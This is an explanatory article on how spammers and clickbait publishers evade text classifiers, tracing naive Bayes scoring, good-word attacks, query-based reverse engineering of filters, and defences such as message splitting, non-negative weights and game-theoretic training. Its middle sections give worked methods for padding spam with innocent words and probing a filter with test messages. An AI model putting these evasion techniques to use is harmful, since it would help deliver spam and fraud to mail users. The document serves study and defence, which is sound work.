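# How spammers and clickbait publishers evade text classifiers, and the defences against them

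## How a text filter scores a message and what a sender can change

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a few classes. Spam filters classify messages as spam, which is unsolicited bulk mail that advertises or defrauds, or as legitimate mail, which specialists call ham. Clickbait detectors do similar work on headlines and social media posts. Some senders and publishers earn money when a message arrives or a reader clicks, so they have a lasting reason to learn which features of a text the classifier measures and to change them. Evasion means changing a message so that a fixed classifier passes it while the message still serves the sender's purpose.

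The first filters looked for keyword patterns that people wrote by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) describes spending about six months on such rules. A search for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each tightening of the rules blocked more innocent messages. Graham then turned to a statistical method, which Sahami and colleagues had tried on spam in 1998. It counts the words in mail that somebody has already sorted into spam and legitimate messages, and uses those counts to set how much weight each word gets.

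### From words to a probability

To score a message, a filter first turns its text into features, which are measurable properties such as the presence of a word. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, did this with 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam and the rest from a mailing list for linguists. They reduced each word to its base form, so that "earning" became "earn", and kept between 50 and 700 words whose presence or absence best indicated whether a message was spam. Each message became a row of ones and zeros showing which of those words it contained. This representation discards word order and every word not on the list.

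A naive Bayes filter combines these features by Bayes' theorem, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds. The filter starts from the prior odds, the ratio of spam to ham in the mail as a whole. For each feature it holds a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the feature turns up in spam than in ham. Multiplying them all gives the odds that this particular message, *x*, is spam:

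$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{ham}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})}\times\prod_i\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{ham})}$$

Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1:1. A message contains one word that appears in 20% of spam and 1% of ham, a ratio of 20:1, and another that appears in 10% of spam and 2% of ham, a ratio of 5:1. If nothing else in the message changes the odds, they are 1 × 20 × 5, or 100:1. The spam probability is then 100/101, or about 0.99, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocks the message.

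The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class, which real words are not. If the two words in the example nearly always occurred together, the second would add almost no information, but the filter would still multiply by five, and the resulting 0.99 would be too high. Androutsopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is usually too simple, but point to many studies in which the classifier works surprisingly well anyway.

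Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, write the same rule in logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The two words contribute 3.00 and 1.61 (the natural logarithms of 20 and 5), for a total of 4.61. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9:1, or 2.20. The message is therefore 2.41 above the threshold, and any changes that lower its score by at least that much will get it delivered. Dropping the weaker word is not enough, because it leaves odds of roughly 20:1, a probability of about 0.95. The sender can instead drop the stronger word or, in principle, keep both and add words that are typical of ham.

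Graham's own filter splits the whole message, including the headers, into tokens (words and word-like strings) and scores only the fifteen whose spam probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5. One unusual spam contained "madam" and "promotion", at 0.99 each, but also "shortest" and "mandatory", at about 0.05. Its combined score was 0.9027, barely enough to block it. Another spam got through because it contained many names of programming languages, which were common in Graham's legitimate mail. Those words would not have affected the score on most people's filters, which is why Graham wanted each user to have a separate set of word probabilities.

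The score also depends on the prior, which changes over time. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett computed the daily share of spam in one person's mail over a month and found that it ranged from 32% to 90%. If a message's only evidence is the 5:1 word, its spam probability is about 0.70 on the 32% day, and the filter delivers it. On the 90% day, the same message has a spam probability of about 0.98, and the filter blocks it.

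### Two kinds of error

A filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of spam it misses. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

Operators generally accept more missed spam in order to protect legitimate mail, because missed spam only briefly annoys the reader, whereas a lost message may have been a job offer. Graham estimated that losing a legitimate message (a false positive) is an order of magnitude worse for most users. He also noticed that the better a filter is, the less often people check the spam folder, so each false positive does more harm. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) point out that most learning algorithms nonetheless treat the two errors as equally bad during training, and that the low false positive rate comes only from the threshold chosen afterwards.

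Androutsopoulos and colleagues make the choice explicit. If blocking a legitimate message is λ times as costly as letting a spam through, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which means a probability threshold of

$$t=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The right value of λ depends on what happens to a blocked message. If the filter flags suspected spam but leaves it in the inbox, the two errors are about equally bad, so λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it returns the message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address, they suggest λ = 9, which gives the 0.9 of the example above. If it deletes the message, a λ of 999 is reasonable, and the threshold rises to 0.999. A higher threshold protects more ham but also lets more spam through, and the example message, at 100:1, would now reach the inbox without any evasion.

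Commercial filters now do very well at both catching spam and avoiding false positives. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (June 2026) reports that one product, Bitdefender GravityZone Premium, caught 99.982% of the spam with no false positives, missing about 18 in every 100,000 spam messages. That rate applies to the spam in the test and doesn't measure how well the product would catch a message reworked specifically to get past it.

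### Classifiers that read words in context

Many newer classifiers are transformers, neural networks whose representation of each token depends on the tokens around it, so a word has no fixed ratio that a sender could look up and subtract. Large language models are transformers trained on very large bodies of text. They can classify an email either after further training on labelled examples (fine-tuning) or from instructions alone. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) examines a model fine-tuned to detect phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). One attention head, a component that sets how much each token draws on the others, linked words that form threats, connecting "permanent" to "suspension" and "must" to "You".

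These models use context, but they still depend on patterns in their training data. The best model in the same study classified 91% of held-out emails correctly, but when Bobe and colleagues traced individual decisions back to words, it appeared to have learned to treat formal, corporate prose as legitimate. In one newsletter labelled as spam, "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", so the model let it through. This explanation is based on a few cases inspected by hand, and an automated audit flagged about 18% of the emails as possibly mislabelled. Still, the pattern fits the findings of *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), which used actors' names in film reviews as misleading cues and identified attention heads that pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole text.

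Rewording affects some models more than others. For *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 real emails, then tested two large language models with no task-specific training on the originals and variants. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was as accurate or slightly more so. Both were good at detecting phishing but poor at detecting ordinary spam. They caught only 25% and 29% of the spam when shown the subject and body, and classified nearly all the rest as valid mail. Toth and colleagues attribute this to the thin boundary between spam and the marketing mail that people have agreed to receive.

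### What the sender controls

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) separates the features of an email by who controls them. The sender has complete control of the content, including the wording, the characters that spell the words, and the layout code that arranges them on the screen. Fawcett's examples from the early 2000s include stray punctuation inside the names of drugs and invisible HTML comments in the middle of "click here". A person can still read these words, but a program that looks for exact matches misses them. The sender also decides how many messages to send, when to send them, and which addresses and machines to use. However, the sender cannot fully determine a message's route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays add on the way.

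A sender can alter a spam message only so far, because it is worth sending only if some recipients can read the offer and act on it. It therefore needs intelligible text and a link, an address or a phone number. Dalvi and colleagues represent this limit in their model by assigning a cost to each change. The spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the gain from getting through.

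Graham was optimistic because of this constraint. He expected filters to reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, which would attract too few buyers to be profitable. By his figures, response rates were already at best 15 per million messages. In his *Plan for Spam FAQ*, he adds that it is hard to get a message past filters that already recognize its link, and that a euphemism stops working once many spammers adopt it, because filters then assign it a high spam probability.

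Graham wrote that sales pitches stand out unless your regular mail is all sales pitches. That exception weakens his argument, because much regular mail now consists of sales pitches, such as newsletters, receipts with offers attached and promotions from shops. A spammer who writes like a legitimate marketer may lose very little persuasiveness, and the results of Toth and colleagues suggest that at least some capable models will then struggle to tell spam from legitimate marketing by its text.

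### Evasion, poisoning and drift

Poisoning changes the classifier by planting messages in the data it will next learn from, whereas evasion leaves the classifier unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes the two by stage, with poisoning attacks occurring during training and evasion attacks after deployment. The distinction matters in practice because many filters retrain on the mail they receive. Graham's design had a "delete as spam" button that fed every rejected message back into the word counts, which keeps the filter up to date but also lets outsiders influence it.

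To evade a classifier, a sender needs some idea of what it responds to, but not necessarily its code. A sender with black-box access can submit messages and see the verdicts, but not how the classifier reaches them. For email, this can be as simple as sending test messages to their own account that uses the same filter.

Spam also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with filters. Researchers use the term "concept drift" for any change over time in the data a classifier receives. In one archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett found that "christmas" surged late in the year and that "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in a single week, during a wave of advance-payment scams. In April 2003, a flood of spam advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards. It soon dried up, and its vocabulary became much less useful for identifying spam.

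An adversary's response differs from ordinary drift because the filter causes it. Dalvi and colleagues write that methods for handling drift allow the data to change, but not as "a function of the classifier itself". Retraining on recent mail is a sensible way to handle seasonal changes, such as those at Christmas. Retraining against a spammer, however, prompts another change, because the new filter penalises new features and gives the spammer a reason to drop them. The two kinds of change can look alike in an archive, since both appear as words that come and go, and word counts alone do not show whether a change would have happened without the filter.

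### Clickbait, where the wording is the offence

Researchers agree less about what clickbait is. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (Nofar, Portal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as sensational or misleading headlines that provoke curiosity and often promise more than the article delivers. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "I saved you a click"; Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, the deliberate omission of information to make readers curious enough to click, and treats sensationalism as a separate problem. In the broad sense, clickbait is a headline or post that attracts clicks by withholding key information or exaggerating what the content offers.

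Mordecki and colleagues tested their definition on 3,500 Spanish-language tweets from 18 news outlets, each labelled by three people. Annotators can't see a headline writer's intentions, so they ignored the word "deliberately" in the definition and judged whether the text left out something that was not obvious from context. Their agreement was 0.825, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.36 to 0.73 in earlier work. A November 2020 headline saying that a Real Madrid player had tested positive for coronavirus counts as clickbait, because by then the news was which player. A similar headline about an unnamed golfer that June does not, because a first case at the tournament was news in itself. A clickbait headline can still lead to a sound article. One tweet invited readers to find out the day's price of the dollar in Argentina, and the article gave the price.

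Rewording can stop a headline being clickbait, but reworded spam is still spam because the offer, such as pills or a loan, stays the same. A headline is clickbait because of its wording. If an editor adds a player's name that the headline had withheld, it is no longer clickbait, so getting it past the detector doesn't count as evasion. Evasion happens only when the new headline passes and still withholds information or exaggerates. An experimenter who rewrites spam can therefore keep the original labels and count how many messages get through, while one who rewrites clickbait needs people to judge the new headlines.

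## Adding innocent words to spam

The example message had spam odds of 100:1, and the filter blocks anything above 9:1. Suppose the spammer keeps both incriminating words and adds a word that appears eight times as often in ham as in spam, a likelihood ratio of 1:8. The odds fall to 12.5:1 and the spam probability falls from 0.99 to 0.93, still above the threshold of 0.9. A second such word lowers the odds to about 1.6:1 and the probability to 0.61, so the filter delivers the message.

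A good word is one that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. A good word attack adds enough of these words to a spam message to bring its score below the filter's threshold. The spammer can't see the filter's word counts, so they have to work out which words are good and how many the message needs.

### Early experiments

*So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) describes early attempts in which spammers padded messages with whatever text was available, such as random dictionary words or part of a book or wire story. Graham's filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. Most of the random words had never appeared in Graham's mail, so the filter treated them as neutral. The pasted passages resembled neither spam nor Graham's correspondence.

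John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, tested this in two 2004 experiments, which he describes in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the first, he added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the mail. A second Bayesian filter learned from the results which added words had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam delivered.

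Spammers could also find a person's innocent words without sending ten thousand messages to one mailbox. In the mailing list exchange *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reports collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his own email address on the public internet. Around 40% of them were "pure ham". Spammers can therefore find quite a few innocent words for anyone with a public web page, which weakens Paul Graham's case for personal filters, because it assumes that they cannot.

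In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded spam with words from a list of common English words, a middle course between random words and personal ones. They took one short spam advertising a spyware remover, added between 10 and 400 words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 random dictionary words added, the filter SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, ham and "unsure", put 978 of the 1,000 versions in "unsure" and none in ham. With 100 common words, it put 943 in ham. A second filter, CRM114, caught every version of both kinds, and the common words pushed its median score further towards spam.

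Graham-Cumming later summarised this result as 50 common words defeating SpamBayes. That is true only if "unsure" counts as delivered, because at 50 words SpamBayes marked 984 versions "unsure" and passed none as ham. The test was also narrow, using a single source message and leaving out nearly all the header information that most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. According to conference notes by a SpamAssassin developer, on a wiki run by Apache (2004), the headers were left out because the spam and ham came from different collections, so the headers would have revealed which messages were spam.

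Real spammers were also starting to add innocent content. According to a talk on Hotmail's mail summarised in the same notes, no spam in a 2003 sample contained added innocent links, but 10% did in 2004. Some senders hid the innocent words from readers by matching the text to the background colour, which *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) calls a spammer favourite.

### Two filters of the same form

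Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek gave the attack its name and its standard measurements in 2005. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compare two kinds of filter. One is the naive Bayes filter. The other is a maximum entropy filter, which statisticians know as logistic regression. Like naive Bayes in its logarithmic form, the maximum entropy filter adds up the weights of the features present and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold:

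$$\text{block if}\quad \sum_i w_i x_i > T$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the message has feature *i* and 0 if it does not. Words typical of spam have positive weights and good words have negative ones. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately from that word's likelihood ratio, while maximum entropy training sets all the weights together, choosing the combination that best predicts the labels. Words that usually occur together can therefore split the weight between them under maximum entropy training.

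Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. They discarded features that occurred fewer than ten times, which left almost 290,000. They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%. This is very high for email, and they attribute part of it to volunteers who mislabelled mail or disagreed about what spam is. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

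They also tried a false positive rate of 5% and found the filters easier to beat. Blocked spam exceeds the higher threshold by less, so fewer good words are needed to bring its score below the threshold.

To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would then get half the blocked spam through. The heaviest good word in the naive Bayes filter weighed −0.13, so a spammer would need at least eight words. The heaviest in the maximum entropy filter weighed −0.63, so two words of that weight would be enough. The maximum entropy filter was therefore easier to evade, despite being more accurate, provided that the spammer could find its heaviest good words.

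### Guessing without feedback

In a passive attack, the spammer never sees the filter's verdicts and has to guess which words to add. Lowd and Meek tested three ways of guessing. The first was to pick dictionary words at random. The second was to take the most frequent words in four collections of ordinary English: Reuters news, written English, spoken English, and messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The third was to rank words by how much more frequent they were in one of those collections than in a public archive of spam. From the average weight of the words on each list, they calculated how many words a spammer would need to add to get half the blocked spam delivered.

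| Choice of words | Reference text | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most frequent | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most frequent | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most frequent | Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Highest relative frequency | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Highest relative frequency | Written English | 133 | 305 |
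| Highest relative frequency | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Highest relative frequency | Usenet | 257 | 149 |

The calculation gave a negative number for random dictionary words because, on average, they made a message look more like spam. By then, most email was spam, and much of it contained random words, so a rare word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a friend. Graham had found such words neutral in 2003. Spammers seem to have made the tactic ineffective by overusing it, though differences between Graham's filter and Hotmail's mail may also partly explain the different results.

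Frequent words work better, but a spammer has to add many of them. They are common in both spam and legitimate mail, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1:1 and each one barely changes the score. Ranking words by their frequency in public text relative to spam works because it approximates the likelihood ratios from which naive Bayes derives its weights. The spammer cannot see the legitimate mail but can use public text in its place, and spam is easy to obtain.

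Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 words or fewer could get half the blocked spam past either a naive Bayes or a maximum entropy filter, without feedback from the filter. This result required a different list for each filter, with 112 words chosen using Reuters for naive Bayes and 149 chosen using Usenet for maximum entropy. The best reference text for one filter was the worst for the other. To expect the same success against both, a spammer who did not know which filter was in use would have needed about 256 words from the spoken English list.

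Some filters made it far easier to guess which words to add. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, whereas SpamBayes counted only whether the word was present. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a spam that POPFile had scored at 0.9998 and added the word "one" a thousand times. "One" is almost neutral, with a ham-to-spam ratio of only 1.15:1, but multiplying that ratio by itself a thousand times gives more than 10<sup>60</sup>, and the spam probability fell to practically zero. Between 50% and 80% of the hundred most common words they listed were likelier to appear in ham than in spam, according to the databases of long-time users, so a spammer picking one blindly would succeed more often than not.

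They propose ignoring more common words, ignoring words whose probability is close to 0.5, or capping how many repetitions count. The cap would have to be low, since by the same arithmetic about 60 repetitions would have brought this message to even odds. These remedies address weak words used in bulk but not the strong words on Lowd and Meek's lists.

### Querying the filter

In an active attack, the spammer has black-box access to the filter, meaning they can test messages on it. Lowd and Meek's method begins with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. The spammer changes the accepted message into the blocked one, a word at a time, until the verdict changes. The last two versions differ by a single word and fall on either side of the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds candidate words, one at a time, to the version that is barely spam. A word counts as good if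 adding it makes the filter accept the message.

This method finds good words but does not rank them. To find the strongest ones, the spammer adds a word typical of spam to a message that already contains a good word. If the message still gets through, the good word must carry more weight than the spammy one. Repeating the test with different spammy words gradually narrows the list to the good words with the most weight, but takes many more test messages.

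| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Heaviest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

With feedback from the filter, a spammer can get half the blocked spam past either filter by adding 30 words. Nine are enough for the maximum entropy filter, which had been the more accurate of the two. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

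Tens of thousands of queries are worthwhile only if they get enough spam through the filter. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. Small and personal filters are therefore less attractive targets. Lowd and Meek's experiment used one global filter because each volunteer had labelled too few messages to train a personal one.

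### Learning enough to evade

Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, replace that assumption with a problem they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can test any other message against the filter. Changes to the message carry a penalty, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model, and in the simplest version each word added or removed adds 1 to the total. The attacker must find the accepted message with the lowest total penalty, or one whose penalty is at most *k* times the lowest, for a fixed *k*.

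A type of filter is learnable in this sense if the attacker can always succeed with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. This requires much less than copying the filter, because 23,000 words allow 2<sup>23,000</sup> possible combinations, and the attacker can ignore how the filter would classify nearly all of them.

Some filters resist even this attack. Lowd and Meek describe a rule that accepts only two specific messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message. A linear filter is vulnerable because each word has the same weight whatever else the message contains. A word that gets one borderline message through lowers the spam score of any other message by the same amount, so what the attacker learns from one test applies to the others.

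An attacker cannot always learn everything about a linear filter. When features are simply present or absent, Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a given word would change the verdict on any message is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. The attacker doesn't need the answer, though, because a cruder procedure is enough. It starts from the accepted message, which differs from the intended spam in many words, and undoes every difference that isn't needed to pass the filter. It then replaces two old changes with one new one wherever it can, and stops when no swaps remain.

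The resulting message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the procedure stopped at a message with more than twice as many changes as the best one. Because the best message gets under the threshold with so few changes, at least one of them must lower the spam score by more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The procedure would have swapped those two changes for that one, so it could not have stopped.

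Lowd and Meek ran a faster version of the procedure 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, on the same Hotmail filters. The median run came within 17% of the minimum, and no run was more than 50% above it. Against the maximum entropy filter, the median solution took 10 changes and 119,000 queries with a list of 23,000 words, and 12 changes and 10,000 queries with only the 1,000 most common English words. Naive Bayes took more queries, with a median of 261,000 on the long list and 6.5 million in the worst run. "Polynomial" describes how the number of queries grows, so the number itself can still be large. The more specialised search for good words needs only a few thousand queries.

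The procedure failed to start in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because other features outweighed the words in the body and changing those words never altered the verdict. Lowd and Meek expect that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve this. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows what the features are and that the filter stays the same throughout. They leave open how useful the attacker's knowledge would be after the filter is retrained.

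Later researchers reduced the need for queries. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a "magic word" attack, in which the attacker trains a filter, uses it to find words that lower a spam score, and adds those words to spam aimed at somebody else's filter. The attack worked against traditional models even when the attacker knew little or nothing about the target. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) note that most earlier work focused on good words and traditional models. They attacked six deep learning filters. Lowd and Meek's guarantee does not hold for these filters because they do not give each word a fixed weight.

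### Cutting off feedback and retraining

In an active attack, the spammer needs to learn whether the filter accepted each message. Graham-Cumming therefore recommends hiding that result by blocking remote images, suppressing non-delivery reports and keeping error messages during delivery from revealing it. This is easy and effective for a personal filter. It helps a large provider much less, because a spammer can open an account there and check the inbox, and it does nothing against a passive attack.

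Lowd and Meek considered two other defences and rejected both. The first was to detect lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can get around this by pasting in web paragraphs that contain many innocent words. The second was to have the filter occasionally give wrong answers to confuse the attacker. This adds errors for users, and the attacker can repeat each test and average the results.

The researchers do recommend frequent retraining as a defence. Once spammers use a good word heavily, it becomes common in spam, and retraining changes its weight accordingly. To test this, the researchers added words to each spam message until it got through or they had added 100. Adding the good words with the greatest weight cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and 99.9% for the maximum entropy filter. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages, including the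 altered spam, and gave those messages extra weight. On a new set of altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before any attack, and often slightly more.

That result doesn't show how well retraining works against new words, because the retraining and test spam drew on the same list of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary and write that they "assume (and hope!)" a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also raises the spam weight of ordinary words that legitimate senders use, which gives an attacker a way to do deliberate damage.

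### Splitting the message

A good word attack succeeds because the filter adds up the evidence over the whole message, so innocent text in one place can offset a sales pitch in another. Graham suggested in 2003 that a filter might check whether the spammy words in a mixed message all occurred close together. Zach Jorgensen, Yan Zhou and Meador Inge wanted a defence that would work against attacks the filter had not seen, and in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (2008) they turned a similar idea into a training method. They split each message into segments and classify it as spam if at least one segment is spam.

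The technique, multiple-instance learning, comes from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and is active if any one of them binds to the target. The training labels apply to whole messages and not to segments. The method therefore searches for word weights that make the combined verdicts match the labels, using this rule for the combination:

$$P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})=1-\prod_j\bigl(1-P(\text{spam}\mid\text{segment}_j)\bigr)$$

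If the message in the running example is split so that one segment contains the two incriminating words and another contains the two innocent ones, the first segment has a spam probability of 0.99 and the second about 0.015 (odds of 1:64). Combining them gives 1 − (0.01 × 0.985), which is still 0.99, compared with 0.61 for the undivided message. More innocent words would lower the second segment's probability, but they could not bring the combined probability below 0.99.

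The defence depends on how the filter splits the message, and Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. The simplest cuts the message in half, on the theory that spammers put the innocent words at the top or the bottom to keep the pitch readable. Another, split-term, ignores position and sorts the words into spammy, neutral and innocent groups according to their frequencies in the training mail. The other two compare the message with the average spam and the average legitimate message to derive one version that resembles spam and one that resembles legitimate mail.

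They tested these on 36,674 messages from a public collection made for the 2006 TREC spam-filtering evaluation. They divided the messages into batches in date order, trained on one batch and tested on the next. They added up to 500 good words to a random half of the spam in each test batch and left the training mail unchanged. They adjusted every filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam, and measured recall, the share of all spam caught.

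| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split by projection on averages | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Split by subtraction of averages | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression, no split | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine, no split | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes, no split | 0.984 | 0.500 |

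Because only half the spam carried added words, a recall of 0.5 means that nearly all the altered messages got through. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used, so a spammer could do this much damage with a rough list. A filter based on data compression, which processes characters instead of words, did fairly well at first because it processed only the first 2,500 bytes of each message by default, and the good words were at the end. When Jorgensen and colleagues raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, its recall under the same attack fell to 0.627.

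### The cost to legitimate mail

Splitting can make a filter block legitimate messages, because they contain suspicious words too. Suppose a legitimate email contains the 20:1 word from the running example and two innocent words at 1:8. Scored whole, its spam probability is 0.24. If the filter splits it by type of word, the suspicious segment scores 0.95, the combined result is also 0.95, and the filter blocks the message. Training would adjust the weights to avoid some of these errors, but a filter that doesn't let innocent words offset suspicious ones loses real evidence that a message is legitimate.

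Jorgensen and colleagues held precision (the share of flagged messages that are really spam) at 0.9 for every filter, so they report this drawback as missed spam rather than as a false positive rate. On unaltered mail, split-term missed 3.7% of the spam and plain logistic regression missed 1.4%. They also calculated how often each filter wrongly scored a random legitimate message as more likely to be spam than a random spam message, which was 5.4% of the time for split-term and 1.9% for logistic regression. By that measure, split-term became the better filter only once spammers had added about 40 words to half their messages.

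The precision setting allows a high error rate on legitimate mail. About two-thirds of the messages in the TREC collection are spam, so a filter that catches 96% of the spam, with one legitimate message among every ten it flags, blocks about a fifth of all legitimate mail. This applies to every filter in the comparison, split or not, and no mail provider would run any of them at that setting. The experiment shows that split-term loses less than the others under attack, but it did not test the method at false positive rates that people accept.

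A sender can get around split-half fairly easily. Jorgensen and colleagues scattered short runs of good words through the text instead of putting them at the end, so that both halves contained enough to mask the spam content, and recall dropped from 0.673 to 0.506. A very long block of good words also works because it extends into both halves. Neither method affects split-term, which does not use word position. But when the attacker knew the training data and the chosen features, and added every available good word to all the spam, split-term's recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772. Logistic regression's recall fell to 0.057 and its precision to 0.113. Jorgensen and colleagues consider all the filters defeated for practical purposes at that point.

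Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, extend this reasoning by forbidding negative weights altogether. Good words then have a weight of zero, so adding them doesn't change a message's score. In tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the filter, adding seven words got every spam in the 2006 TREC mail past an ordinary logistic regression filter, and four words were enough on the 2007 mail. No spam got past the constrained filter this way. To evade it, a spammer has to remove or disguise the words that indicate spam, which takes more work and may weaken the pitch.

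Accuracy on unaltered mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 one. Fleshman and colleagues consider this kind of loss acceptable because in their parallel tests on malware it came mostly from missed threats rather than false alarms. But if the 2007 test mail had the same share of spam as the whole collection, their precision and recall figures imply that the ordinary filter wrongly blocked about 0.2% of legitimate messages and the constrained one about 7%. The researchers suggest running both filters and switching to the constrained one only during an attack. A large mail provider receives padded spam every day, so it could end up leaving the constrained filter on permanently.

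## Training a filter against the spammer's predicted response

Retraining repairs a filter only after spammers have found the words that defeat it, and a filter without negative weights ignores evidence that helps identify legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to use that evidence and still prepare for the attack. If a filter's designers know how much a spammer gains from a delivered message and loses by each change to it, they can calculate how the spammer will disguise any message. They can then build a filter that accounts for the disguise.

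### The rules of the game

Dalvi and colleagues treat filtering as a game in which each side collects points. In their experiments, the filter gains 1 point for every correct verdict and loses 1 for every spam it delivers. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game. The model can also deduct points for measuring a feature. This matters in a field such as counter-terrorism, where collecting information takes staff and equipment, but reading the words of an email takes almost no effort.

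The points determine the filter's threshold. Blocking a message earns more on average than delivering it when the odds of spam exceed

$$\frac{U(\text{deliver ham})-U(\text{block ham})}{U(\text{block spam})-U(\text{deliver spam})}$$

where *U* is the number of points for each outcome. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5:1. A penalty of 1,000 raises it to 500.5:1.

The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through the filter and nothing for a blocked one, and loses points for each change to a message. The lost points can represent effort or lost sales, since some changes weaken the pitch. The spammer cannot alter other people's legitimate mail.

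The filter's builders first train an ordinary naive Bayes filter on untampered mail. The spammer then chooses the best disguise against that filter, and the builders replace the first filter with the one that does best against those disguises. Each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose. The spammer also knows the weight of every word in the first filter, but does not expect the replacement.

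### The cheapest disguise

On a logarithmic scale, the example message scores 4.61 and the threshold is 2.20, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 2.41. Suppose that adding a word reduces the spammer's gain by 1 point, and that removing the stronger of the two incriminating words reduces it by 5 because the pitch suffers. Removing that word would lower the score by 3.00, which is enough. Adding one good word with a ratio of 1:8 lowers the score by only 2.08, but adding two such words lowers it by 4.16 and reduces the gain by 2 points. This is the smallest reduction that gets the message past the filter, and it leaves the spammer with a net gain of 18 points. A spammer who stood to gain only 1.5 points from delivery would not add the words, and the filter would block the message.

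In general, the spammer looks for the set of changes *S* that solves

$$\min_S\sum_{i\in S}c_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S}d_i\ge g$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of change *i*, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the amount by which it lowers the score, and *g* is the gap between the message's score and the threshold.

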